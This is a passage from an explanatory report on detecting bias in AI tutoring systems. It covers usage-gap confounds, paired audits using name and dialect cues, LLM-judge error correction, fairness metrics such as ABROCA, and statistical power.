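The estimated grade losses were larger for first-generation students, the first in their family to go to university. They may have depended more on the contact with instructors that the tutor replaced, or the tutor may have served them less well. The study randomised only 30 instructors, so chance differences in teaching or grading could also have affected the estimates. The study's summary gives no results by gender, race or first language.

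The reading trials are the only ones here with published results on who used the tutor. Among children working alone, those who used it tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. Robinson and colleagues also collected data on gender, race, income and English-learner status, but they emphasise the differences in attainment and special education. They suggest that some children may have been excused as a deliberate accommodation, although the original plan was for everyone to take part.

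*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, reports on a British trial in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor. The trial involved 165 students in five secondary schools. The human tutors approved 76% of the AI's draft messages with almost no changes, and students learned at least as much as those who chatted with a human tutor alone. The main results are averages, with no breakdown by group. The platform opened each chat and presented the tutor as human, according to Oreopoulos and Low, so the trial can't show who would choose an AI tutor. The supervisors could also have removed an openly biased message before a student saw it.

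### Why a gap in use is weak evidence of bias

About 100 of the 235 children assigned to use the reading tutor alone never logged on, so they can't have been reacting to how it treated them, though a few might have heard complaints from classmates. Low use across a whole class, as with Khanmigo, is also poor evidence of bias against one group.

Differences in prior attainment can produce a gap in use between groups even if the tutor treats everyone equally well. Suppose that 70% of high achievers and 45% of low achievers use a tutor, whatever their group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are high achievers, 60% of the first group and 55% of the second will use it. The five-point gap disappears among students with the same attainment.

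Lower-attaining students sometimes use AI more than their classmates. The OECD (2026) reports that higher performers in PISA tend not to use AI. Education Week (2026) describes a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in which many who were struggling at school used AI more often. Weaker students may use a general chatbot more than their classmates but a school's reading tutor less. One possible reason is that a chatbot can write their homework, whereas a tutor like Khanmigo prompts them to do the work themselves.

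Confidence and attitudes may differ between groups before anyone uses a tutor. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults and found that men were consistently more positive about LLMs than women. Only 4% of the sample were students, so the result may not carry over to schools. Help-seeking habits also affect how students use a tutor. Chen and colleagues describe a chemistry course in which weaker students tended to ask the AI tutor before trying a problem, while stronger students used it selectively, so more use was not a sign that the tutor served the weaker students better.

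School rules can stop students from using AI tutors altogether. New York City has banned AI tools for elementary and middle school students for the current school year, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Families have rules too. In the Pew survey, 58% of parents approved of chatbots for homework help, Fortune (2026) reports; the other 42% did not say they approved. If one group more often attends schools that ban AI, its records will show a sudden drop in use that the tutor's replies did not cause.

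The table lists the main rival explanations and the data that would help to separate each one from bias.

| Explanation | What the evidence suggests | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Prior attainment | Higher achievers used the reading tutor more | Use by students from different groups with equal scores on an independent earlier test |
| Confidence | Attitudes to AI differ by gender among adults | Confidence ratings from before the first session |
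| Help-seeking habits | Most Tennessee students rarely messaged after mistakes | How often the same students ask teachers or open ordinary hints |
| Access | Use of the reading tutor varied sixfold between two schools | Records of devices, connections and sessions that took place |
| Rules against AI | Some school systems ban it | The dates and scope of rules at school and at home |
| General lack of interest | Most students in all the Tennessee schools used Khanmigo little | The same students' use of other software and interest in the subject |
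| No further need | Tennessee students left the sessions as their scores rose | Test scores and the date and reason for leaving |

Researchers should measure confidence and reading ability before students start using the tutor. Suppose a tutor mishears a child for a month, and she loses confidence and stops using it. If researchers measure her confidence only at the end, low confidence will seem to explain why she stopped, and adjusting for it will hide the effect of the mishearing. The tutor's own estimate of her reading has the same problem, because the mishearing lowered it. An independent reading test before the first session would avoid this.

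### The missing experiment

Some of the trials had some of the necessary data. In Tennessee, the researchers had students' messages, practice records and demographic details, but they analysed what students wrote rather than whether Khanmigo's replies differed by group. In Sierra Leone, they analysed Gemini's replies but could not link a conversation to an individual student, because pairs of students shared devices.

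The Sierra Leone focus groups produced a small example of replies that suited the students poorly. One teacher said that children were puzzled when Gemini answered "Exactly!", because they were used to classmates clapping for a correct answer, and the teacher had to explain that it was praise. Nobody could check whether these children used Gemini less afterwards, and they had little opportunity to use it less because the teacher scheduled the lessons.

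To test whether bias makes students stop using an AI tutor, a study would need to record each reply, its quality and whether the student returned, in a setting where students were free to stop. If bias drives students away, use should fall after poor replies, mainly among the students who received them. Even this pattern would not be conclusive, because a tired or distracted child may read aloud less clearly, be misheard more often and also be less likely to return.

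Random assignment would solve that problem without giving any child a deliberately biased tutor. A developer could give an improved speech recogniser to a random half of the children whose accents the old one handled badly. If those children returned more often than the other half, poor recognition had been discouraging them. Any remaining gap in return rates between them and their classmates could have another cause, or could come from errors the new recogniser still makes.

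To test whether unequal treatment affects use, a developer could hide students' names from the model for a random half of each group. If hiding names raised one group's use but not another's, the model's response to names would be the likely reason. If it made no difference, the model might still be responding to other cues, such as dialect.

Such an experiment could be done with about 800 children from the affected group, 400 using the old recogniser and 400 using the new one. If 45% of children with the old recogniser and 55% with the new one were still using the tutor after a month, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more children if researchers randomised whole classes instead of individual children.

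Schools in England have already run four-week trials of the AI tutor Medly in which a platform randomly assigned access to individual secondary students within a class (*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, 2026). A larger trial of an AI tutor is planned or under way at Eedi, with 1,525 students in ten British schools over 12 weeks, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Even in a trial of that size, an affected group would have to make up more than half of the sample to include 800 students.

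## How can a tutor be tested for bias before students use it?

Developers and schools can run a paired audit before students use a tutor. An audit costs little, but its result depends on the cues, the scoring and the number of pieces of work.

A full audit has seven steps:

1. Choose the product, and record its version and settings.
2. Collect real student work of the kind the product will receive.
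3. Choose the cues, and combine every piece of work with each of them.
4. Send each request several times.
5. Score the responses without knowing which cue produced them.
6. Subtract one score from the other within each pair.
7. Report the size, direction and uncertainty of the average difference, separately for each cue.

### Testing the product on real work

A product's instructions, safeguards and student records can each add or remove bias, so auditing only the underlying model can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

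Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit, assessed four products for teachers, including MagicSchool and the version of Gemini in Google Classroom. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), its researchers asked these two products for a plan to help a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They sent the request 50 times with names typical of White students and 50 times with names typical of Black students. The plans for Black names were more punitive, but the difference was clear only across the full set of plans. Both companies said they could not reproduce the result, though Google switched off its shortcut for generating such plans while it did more testing. Auditors can make such disputes easier to settle by recording the date, the exact requests and every response.

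All 100 plans were based on the same description, so the test does not show whether the pattern holds for other students. Repetition is more useful when the auditor also has many different pieces of work. It then shows how much the responses vary when the cue stays the same, and a real effect has to be distinguishable from that variation.

Real student work contains the kinds of mistakes that simulated students rarely make, but it also contains clues to the student's identity. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs can infer that identity from an essay. If an essay mentions that its writer plays for the girls' football team, adding a boy's name creates a contradiction, and the tutor may respond to the contradiction instead of the name. The auditor should remove such details or leave the essay out.

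### Choosing the cues

A test that uses explicit labels varies only the student's stated group. These labels usually have the strongest effect, but a tutor may never receive them in actual use. MagicSchool, for example, tells teachers not to enter names or other identifying information. If a product never receives labels, testing with them shows only what might happen if a school later connected it to student records.

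Names are more realistic but harder to interpret. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely signals only one attribute, because it can also suggest ancestry or class. *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adds religion, nationality and age to that list. If the girls in an audit are called Dorothy and Mildred and the boys Jayden and Mason, the tutor may be responding to the ages those names suggest rather than to gender. Auditors can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and matching the groups on the other attributes they suggest.

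The cue used to signal a user's race or gender can reverse an audit's conclusion. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models. They signalled the user's race with a label, a name, a history of earlier chats or a rewrite in African American English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users got more favourable responses, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An audit using a single cue would have contradicted the result from the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

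The result that most cues give is not necessarily right, and with so many requests even a very small difference can count as a reversal. The models also had to answer with a number or with yes or no, whereas a tutor writes freely. But responses for Black and White users given the same kind of cue were much more alike (an average correlation of 0.98) than responses for the same group given different kinds of cue (0.66). An auditor who tests only names may therefore learn little about the effect of race beyond the effect of the names themselves.

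Part of the reason is that the models often did not identify the intended group. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a label, 9–36% of the time from a name, 10% of the time from dialect and less than 2% of the time from earlier chats. Yet dialect could change the advice even when the model did not identify the user's race. One of the open models never identified a user as Black from dialect, but had the largest differences by dialect of the three models. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each separately. For a tutor, the most important cues are the ones it will receive, usually a first name and the student's writing.

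### When rewriting changes more than the dialect

To test a tutor for dialect bias, an auditor needs two versions of a message that differ in dialect but mean the same thing. Harvey and colleagues warn against having an LLM write the second version, because LLMs exaggerate dialect features. They instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from linguists' records of 51 varieties of English. It left many messages unchanged in Chicano English, for which the records list few common features. It also made so many changes to some Appalachian versions that they lost their meaning, and the researchers had to regenerate them.

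Rule-based rewriting may also understate the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes a study in which models' performance on reasoning questions fell considerably less when dialect features were added by rule than when people did the rewriting.

Testers can instead start with real dialect and write the standard version afterwards. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) did this with sentences by speakers of the dialect, and native speakers checked the pairs. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of...* converted dialect features in students' mathematics answers to standard English, and found that small changes in the number of features did not affect the scores that GPT models gave. However, the person who writes the standard version may change more than the dialect, as happened with the paired tweets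 described earlier.

### The dialect audit framework

In 2025, Harvey and colleagues set out a five-step framework for auditing a finished chatbot, using Khanmigo as a running illustration.

| Step | What the auditor does | How it could work for Khanmigo |
|---|---|---|
| Target identification | Chooses a chatbot, then queries it directly or builds a copy from its instructions and underlying model | Build a copy, since the model was public and the researchers obtained what looked like the instructions by asking for them |
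| Prompt collection | Gathers realistic messages | Use Khan Academy's suggested sentence openings or its dataset of real student chats |
| Prompt perturbation | Rewrites the messages in several dialects and varies their formality | Use African American and Chicano English, and add errors typical of different reading levels |
| Response collection | Sends the messages and defines a good response | Look for accurate, patient replies that do not give the answer away, but ignore arithmetic errors, because the copy lacks Khanmigo's calculator |
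| Response evaluation | Compares quality across dialects and checks any copy against the real product | Test whether correctness or the length of conversations varies with dialect and reading level |

The researchers' sample audit was the test of Amazon's Rufus mentioned earlier, which used 720 messages; they did not carry out the Khanmigo audit. Each question appeared in six dialects, including standard American English, and in four forms, from tidy text to lower case with typos and no punctuation. They marked by hand whether each answer was wrong or unsure. Rufus gave wrong answers significantly more often to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to questions in standard American English, and its answers to Indian and Singaporean English were more often unsure.

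Much of the problem came from leaving out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). When questions about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered 6 of 108 wrongly (6%). When they left it out, Rufus responded to 25 of 36 (69%) by searching for other products instead of answering. These 144 messages appear to be 24 versions of six questions, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very large. A tutor might similarly misread "Why the answer negative?", and an auditor could easily test for this.

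The researchers also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and instructions posted online. The copy and the real product agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to give an unsure answer. This is weaker support for using copies than it seems, because two chatbots that were each unsure at random in 5% of their answers would still agree about 90% of the time. A school considering a purchase can avoid relying on a copy by asking the company for access to the product itself.

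### Who scores the responses

An audit that runs 200 essays with each of four cues, three times per cue, produces 2,400 sets of comments. Few teams can read them all, so auditors often use another LLM as a judge. The judge may share the tutor's bias and hide the difference the auditor is looking for.

The judge scoring the tutor's comments should not see the cue about the student's identity. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that LLM judges score the same text differently when only the label naming its author changes. The comments can also reveal the cue. In *Marked Pedagogies*, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote to one student about "young Black leaders". An auditor can mask such phrases before scoring and count them separately, because they are also evidence of bias.

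A judge can make more errors for one group than for another even when the cue is hidden. Suppose that half the comments for each of two groups contain substantive criticism, but for one group the tutor surrounds the criticism with praise. The judge recognises 90% of plain criticism but only 80% of criticism surrounded by praise, and it wrongly finds criticism in 10% of the comments that have none. It will then report criticism in 50% of the comments for one group and 45% for the other, although the true share is the same for both.

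An automated scorer can be accurate overall and still distort a comparison between groups. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study with a true effect of 1.0 and three automated scorers. The least accurate scorer, which was right 85% of the time and made its errors at random, came closest with an estimate of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time but made more errors in one group than the other, and they gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. Yang and Wang also had eight LLMs rescore children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme. Human scores had given an effect size of 0.44. The models' scores all gave smaller effects, from 0.19 to 0.35, even those from gpt-oss-120b, the model that agreed best with the human scorers. Zhao and colleagues used that model as the judge in EduFair-Bench.

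Some judges approve of nearly everything. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested LLM judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs by high school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If an auditor knows such error rates, a standard formula can correct the judged share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give it as

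true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of comments with substantive criticism that the judge correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of comments without it that the judge correctly rejects. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, judged shares of 0.50 and 0.44 correspond to true shares of 0.33 and 0.23, so a real gap of 0.10 appears as 0.06. With the error rates from the programming study, the same gap would appear as about 0.02. A poor judge can therefore make a biased tutor look fair even when the judge's error rates are the same for both groups.

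The auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates from comments that people have also scored. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a test comparing a judge with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples. That may be enough to reject a bad judge, but not to show that its errors are equal across cues. Suppose people scored 200 comments for each cue in the example above, half with substantive criticism and half without. If the auditor estimated separate error rates for each cue, the corrected gap would be 0.10, plus or minus about 0.16. When the expected gap is small, it is safer to have people score a large random set of complete pairs and check whether their scores give the same result as the judge's.

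These scorers must not know the cue either. After four workshops to refine the scoring rules, Zhao and colleagues gave their three annotators only the transcripts, without the student's group or the tutor's name. Scorers should also find a specific question, such as "Does this comment identify a weakness in the argument?", easier to answer consistently than "How helpful is this comment?" In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), people rated 198 chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and the LLM judge's ratings of helpfulness correlated with theirs at only 0.42. People agreed with each other even less.

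An auditor comparing two products should also avoid using an LLM judge built on the same model as one of them. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), LLMs rated their own feedback higher than human experts did, and rated teaching assistants' feedback lower. This bias matters less when an auditor compares cues within one product, because it affects both responses in each pair.

### A worked audit

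Suppose a developer tests a feedback tool on 200 essays, submitting each one under two names that suggest different groups. Human scorers who don't know which name was used record the share of the tool's comments that contain substantive criticism. The share is 0.06 lower on average with the second name, and the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.30.

The standard error of the average is 0.30/√200, or 0.0212. The 95% interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 standard errors, or 0.018 to 0.102. Dividing 0.06 by the standard error gives a z-score of 2.83. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about once in 210 audits.

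Comparing scores within each pair makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the scores for each name have a standard deviation of 0.30 and correlate at 0.5 across essays, which is consistent with the figures above. An auditor who treated the two sets of feedback as unrelated would get a standard error of 0.030 and a z-score of only 2.0.

But the developer probably made more than one comparison. Four pairs of names and three measures of feedback would give 12. If the tool had no bias and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the required z-score from 1.96 to 2.87, so the result of 2.83 narrowly misses significance.

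If the developer had used 400 essays and found the same average and spread, the z-score would have been 4.0 and the result would have passed easily. But the developer has to decide on 400 before the audit starts, because adding essays until a result passes increases the risk of a false alarm. If the true difference is 0.06, an audit of 200 essays has about a 50% chance of passing the corrected test, and an audit of 400 has about an 87% chance. For comparison, Tan and colleagues found that their word lists became fairly stable at 300 essays.

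Repeating each request can also narrow the interval if most of the spread comes from random wording. Collecting five responses per essay and name would reduce a standard deviation of 0.30 to about 0.16 if random wording caused eight-ninths of the variance, but only to about 0.27 if it caused two-ninths. In the second case, adding essays would narrow the interval much more than repeating requests.

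Harvey and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. The limit is 0.05/12 for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second smallest, and so on. The largest p-value below its limit passes, and so does every smaller one. The developer's p-value of 0.0047 would pass if it were the second smallest of the 12. If it were the smallest, it would pass only if at least one other result met its limit.

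Statistical correction can change an audit's findings. In Open University data, Dang and colleagues initially found significant accuracy gaps by age for all four of their networks, but none of the gaps remained significant after correction.

### What the result would justify

A difference that falls short of a strict statistical test does not show that the tool is unbiased. The best estimate is still that the second name reduces criticism, and a developer who has not yet released the product can treat this as a warning and repeat the test on new essays. At five comments per essay, a difference of 0.06 means about three fewer substantive criticisms over ten essays. A student probably wouldn't notice this, but could miss a good deal of advice over a year.

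If the repeat confirmed the difference, the developer could say that this version of the tool gives less substantive criticism on this kind of essay when it receives the second name. Other names from the same group might produce a different result. The audit would not show why the model responds to the name, whether students learn less as a result or whether any of them would stop using the tool. The developer would also have to repeat the audit whenever the model changed.

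Averages can also hide a problem. If a name reduced criticism by 0.10 on personal essays and increased it by 0.10 on science reports, the average difference over equal numbers of each would be zero. Auditors should therefore choose a few important subgroups in advance and report the direction of the difference in each. Searching for the worst result afterwards is riskier. On Eedi, Dang and colleagues found that the accuracy gap by family income was five times as large on the worst skill as it was overall. But they had checked 195 skills, and their measure tends to exaggerate gaps in small samples.

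A result that isn't significant does not show that the tutor treats the groups equally. To show that, the developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 0.05, and check that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. With 200 essays and the same spread, the interval extends about 0.042 either side of the estimate, so the tutor could pass only if the measured difference were smaller than about 0.01. Zhao and colleagues say that even passing their benchmark would not certify that a tutor is fair to real students.

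### When the responses should differ

An audit that treats every difference in treatment as a fault would penalise some good teaching, such as reading instructions aloud to a blind child. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on treating everyone identically. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) describes recognising relevant differences as a complement to equal treatment.

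It is hard to decide which differences between students are relevant. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* reports experiments in which prompts made models distinguish more or less between groups, but early attempts to make them distinguish only where appropriate were not promising. A tutor instructed to consider students' backgrounds might start defining words for English learners but also stop commenting on their arguments.

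Before the test, auditors can list which changes in the tutor's response each cue about a student could justify. Teachers and people from the group concerned should help make the list. For a student with dyslexia, the list might allow shorter paragraphs and an offer to read the text aloud, but not fewer comments on the evidence. For a name that suggests race, it would probably allow no change in the criticism. The auditors then test only the features that should stay the same, and ask teachers to judge whether the permitted changes suit the student.

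The audit should set a minimum standard for responses to every group as well as compare the groups, because a tutor can respond equally poorly to all of them. If it never comments on the reasoning in anyone's essay, for example, the comparison will show no difference on that measure.

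## How can bias be found in a system already in use?

Once students are using a system, its records can show how often it makes mistakes with each group, how much each group learns, and who complains or stops using it. Tests with invented students can't provide this information. But real students also differ in their work, classes and teachers, so a difference between groups may have causes other than bias. An auditor also needs records from many students and has to know which group each student belongs to, which the school may not have recorded.

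### What real records can show

Zhao and colleagues could trace a consistent gap to the tutor because every tutor was given the same simulated student. Records of real students don't allow this. If the invented reading tutor corrects second-language speakers more often, those speakers may be misreading more words, or the tutor may be mishearing them. To find out, someone has to listen to a random sample of recordings from each group and note which words the children read correctly. A sample of disputed corrections would not be enough, because some children never dispute a correction.

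Complaints can also be misleading, because a group that rarely complains may have few problems or may not expect a complaint to help. Complaints are still useful for finding faults that nobody thought to look for, such as a tutor that rejects one dialect's word for "grandmother".

Records of learning and withdrawal measure the harm most directly, but they are also the hardest to attribute to the tutor. They are most informative when an auditor can compare them with the errors the same students experienced.

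### Four checks on a system's decisions

Auditors have several standard ways to compare groups. Each answers a different question.

| Check | What the auditor compares | A possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | How often the system makes each kind of mistake | The tutor rejects 22% of correctly read words in one group and 4% in another |
| Calibration | How often predictions come true | When the program predicts an 80% chance of a right answer, one group is right 80% of the time and another 65% |
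| Differential item functioning | How equally able students from different groups do on the same question | A sum about ski passes is harder for students who have never skied |
| ABROCA | How well the system separates right from wrong answers in each group, at every cut-off | Predictions are less accurate for poorer pupils |

Differential item functioning comes from standardised test design. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, measures it by multiplying the difference in log-odds by 2.35. A value below 1 counts as negligible, 1 to 1.5 as moderate and anything higher as large. If 60% of one group answer a question correctly, a value of 1 means that about 50% of equally able students in the other group do.

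*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) applied this check to a new test. No question showed a notable difference by gender. Three showed moderate differences by race, but none was statistically significant, and two of the three were easier for the group whose treatment the researchers were checking. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a related method to check whether LLMs rate hateful comments more strictly or leniently depending on which group a comment describes.

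This check can miss a bias that affects every question, because auditors usually estimate ability from the same answers they are checking. If a speech recogniser makes mistakes on every word a child reads, she looks like a weaker reader, and no single word seems unusually hard for her. Auditors therefore also need an independent reading test.

ABROCA stands for absolute between-ROC area. To draw an ROC curve, an auditor picks a cut-off and treats every prediction above it as "this student will answer correctly". The auditor then calculates the share of right answers that the program predicted (the true positive rate) and the share of wrong answers that it mistook for right ones (the false positive rate). Repeating this at every cut-off gives a curve. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

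ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |R₁(f) − R₂(f)| df

Here R₁(f) and R₂(f) are the two groups' true positive rates when the false positive rate is f. If one group's curve is higher at some points and lower at others, the differences can cancel out when we compare AUCs, the total areas under each curve. Suppose one group's curve lies above the other's by an area of 0.03 on the left of the graph and below it by 0.03 on the right. The two AUCs are equal, but ABROCA is 0.06.

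### Why the checks can disagree

The tutor in the earlier example, which flagged children for extra help, had equal error rates for girls and boys, but its flags were less reliable for girls. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that a similar conflict is nearly unavoidable when a system gives each child a probability instead of a flag.

Suppose again that 40% of boys and 20% of girls need help. A fair tutor might give the children who need help the same average score, y, in both groups, and those who don't the same average score, x. If the scores are also calibrated, each group's average score must equal the share who need help:

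- boys: 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4
- girls: 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the tutor predicts perfectly. Any real tutor will fail at least one of the three conditions unless equal shares of boys and girls need help.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that a system can still combine calibrated scores with decisions that have equal error rates, and demonstrates this on a tool that predicts reoffending. A school could therefore show teachers accurate probabilities and use a separate rule to decide who gets help. The rule might have to treat two children with the same score differently because they belong to different groups, and a flag would still be weaker evidence for girls than for boys.

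*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from a Canadian college to build and test a copy of an early-warning system, which predicts who will fail to complete a programme. The copy missed 56% of the women who did not complete, compared with 41% of the men. But it wrongly flagged only 3% of the women who did complete, compared with 7% of the men. These comparisons conflict, so whether women or men fare worse depends on whether being overlooked does more harm than an unnecessary warning, which an auditor can't determine from the data.

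Even two measures of accuracy can give different results. On the Eedi records, Dang and colleagues found almost the same gap in error rates by family income for all four networks at a single cut-off (0.089 to 0.092). ABROCA, which compares groups across all cut-offs, was 0.018 for three of the networks and 0.023 for the most accurate one. An auditor who checked only one cut-off would have missed the difference between the most accurate network and the others.

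### How chance inflates ABROCA

ABROCA ignores the direction of each difference, so chance can make it larger but can never bring it below zero. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a program that was equally accurate for two groups, so the true value was zero. The typical ABROCA was still 0.08 with 100 test cases in total, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. An auditor who found 0.08 in a small school would therefore have no reason to suspect bias, even though that value is more than three times the largest gap by income on Eedi.

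An auditor can test how much of an ABROCA value could be chance by shuffling the group labels many times, recalculating ABROCA each time, and comparing the results with the original value, as Du and colleagues did with essay feedback. This randomisation test should keep the same label on all of a student's answers, because answers from the same student tend to be alike.

The test avoids most false alarms, but it often misses real bias. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that with 500 cases per group, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. It couldn't reliably detect a difference of 0.05 even with 2,000 cases in total, and it did much worse when one group, or one kind of answer, made up 90% of the data. The income gap on Eedi was only about 0.02, and the comparison that found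 it used nearly 1.2 million predictions for 6,787 students.

Bias estimates become noisy again when the data are split by skill. On individual Eedi skills, the median ABROCA by income was 0.029 for the most accurate network, but shuffling the labels still gave 0.018. Dang and colleagues found a significant gap in 39 of 195 skills after correction. They treat 39 as an upper limit because they shuffled answers rather than students in that test.

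### An audit of 55 students in Chile

In *Algorithmic Fairness Audit of an AI Tool for Student Assessment*, Carú and Calderón (2026) examined a tool that graded and commented on written work in an engineering course. The tool used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, further trained on 1,240 assignments that instructors had already graded. It received no information about students' groups. Two instructors rated its comments without knowing the student's group or grade.

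| Groups compared | Measure | Averages | p-value | Corrected p-value | Reported effect size (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 women and 32 men | Grade, from 1 to 7 | 5.82 and 6.61 | 0.032 | 0.096 | d = 0.48 (0.02 to 0.94) |
| 6 Indigenous and 49 other students | Match between comments and marking criteria, from 1 to 5 | 2.9 and 3.8 | 0.041 | 0.123 | r = 0.42 (0.01 to 0.73) |
| 19 students working at least 20 hours a week and 36 others | Technical detail in comments | 0.14 and 0.22 | 0.038 | 0.114 | d = 0.51 (0.05 to 0.97) |

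None of the three differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. All the ranges start close to zero, so the true differences could be tiny or large.

The figures for gender are also inconsistent. The printed averages and standard deviations imply an effect of about 0.91 standard deviations, nearly twice the reported 0.48. If the averages are right, the gap in grades would easily survive the correction. The figures for working hours have the same problem. The paper's table also describes that measure as a rating from 1 to 5, which can't produce an average of 0.14.

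Even if the gap in grades were certain, it would not show that the tool was biased, because the women's assignments may have been weaker. The tool's grades correlated at 0.86 with instructors' grades on 124 earlier assignments, but the paper doesn't compare the two sets of grades separately for men and women. The next step is for instructors to grade the 55 assignments without seeing names and check whether the tool marks women lower than they do.

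That check could still miss a bias the tool had learned from instructors. Carú and Calderón report that 78% of the high-scoring past assignments had a concise, technical style. If women more often explain their reasoning at length, both the tool and the instructors might mark them down for it. Graders would need criteria that separate the quality of the analysis from the style.

In the study, 42 students also answered a survey. Of these, 79% doubted that the system was objective, and 76% wanted to see its criteria or be able to appeal to an instructor. One student said the system had treated terms from Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people, as errors. The questions about comments that seemed unfair and ways to make the system fairer probably encouraged criticism. The answers suggest that some students notice this kind of problem, but the study did not test whether those who felt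 misjudged then relied on the system less.

### UPchieve's tests in 2024

UPchieve's comparison of AI estimates with standardised test scores, mentioned earlier, had better evidence of what students knew, because they had taken the test within a week of the tutoring session. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus read 66 session transcripts and estimated each student's score on the test's scale of 0 to 1,400.

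The lack of significant differences by race means little, because the comparison had little chance of finding any. The published statistics imply that the main tests included only 45 or 46 sessions, or about nine for each of five racial groups. With so few sessions, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a very large difference, of at least about 1.4 standard deviations. The largest difference from White students was for Asian students, and it appeared with both models.

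The models' explanations revealed more than the statistics did. The models tended to accept students' claims to be bad at mathematics, whether or not the claims were true. Their explanations also mentioned "professionalism" and "engagement", although the instructions were to consider only mathematics. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more than 90% of students a score of either 0 or 1,400. UPchieve also tried to have models rewrite the transcripts in African American English and in a mixture of Spanish and English, but gave up because the results were stereotyped or entirely in Spanish.

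These models are all out of date, so the tests are mainly of historical interest, but the first fault is still worth looking for in current tutors. If students from one group more often understate their ability, a tutor that accepts their self-assessments will underestimate that group, even without data on who belongs to it.

### Following use and trust over time

A retention curve shows the share of students still using a tutor after each week. The auditor first has to decide what counts as stopping, for example four school weeks without a voluntary session. The auditor should count timetabled sessions separately, because they mostly reflect the teacher's decisions.

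Students who leave the school should not count as having given up the tutor. Suppose 100 students start. In the first week, 10 stop using the tutor, and 10 others then move to a school without it. In the second week, 8 of the remaining 80 stop. This leaves 72 of the original 100 still using the tutor. But each week, 90% of the students who could continue did so, so the retention rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This calculation is the Kaplan-Meier method. It assumes that the students who moved would otherwise have been as likely to keep using the tutor as those who stayed.

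Students may start to respond differently to their mistakes before they stop using a tutor. An auditor can record whether a student who makes a mistake asks the tutor for help, opens an ordinary hint or moves on. Fewer requests for help may mean that the student trusts the tutor less or needs it less, and an independent test can help to show which.

After the tutor makes a mistake, an auditor can check whether the student follows its next piece of advice. If the student begins to ignore correct advice as well as incorrect advice, she has probably stopped trusting the tutor.

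In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) used 10,235 student code submissions from an introductory programming course to measure whether students acted on an AI tutor's feedback and whether they did so correctly. Students' views of the feedback's helpfulness were more closely related to these actions than to its teaching quality alone. A developer could calculate the same measures for each group of students.

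Surveys can measure trust directly, but only if the questions mean the same thing to every student. A second-language speaker might read "I depend on the tutor" as "I can't manage without it", while a classmate reads it as "I find it reliable". A difference in their answers would be weak evidence of a difference in trust. Auditors can interview a few students from each group about how they understand the questions, then test the survey for differential item functioning, which occurs when students with the same score on the other trust questions answer one question differently depending on their group. Any question that shows this pattern needs rewriting.

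The survey should also include students who have stopped using the tutor. Otherwise average trust could rise only because the students who trusted it least have left.

Systems in use need to be checked for bias more than once. The Open University supports more than 200,000 students with a system that predicts who is struggling. The university found that levels of gender and disability bias varied between modules. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a British government report, concludes from this project that universities should monitor fairness continuously.

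### How many students it takes

Suppose that 30% of one group and 40% of another stop using a tutor within a term. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of students needed in each group is approximately

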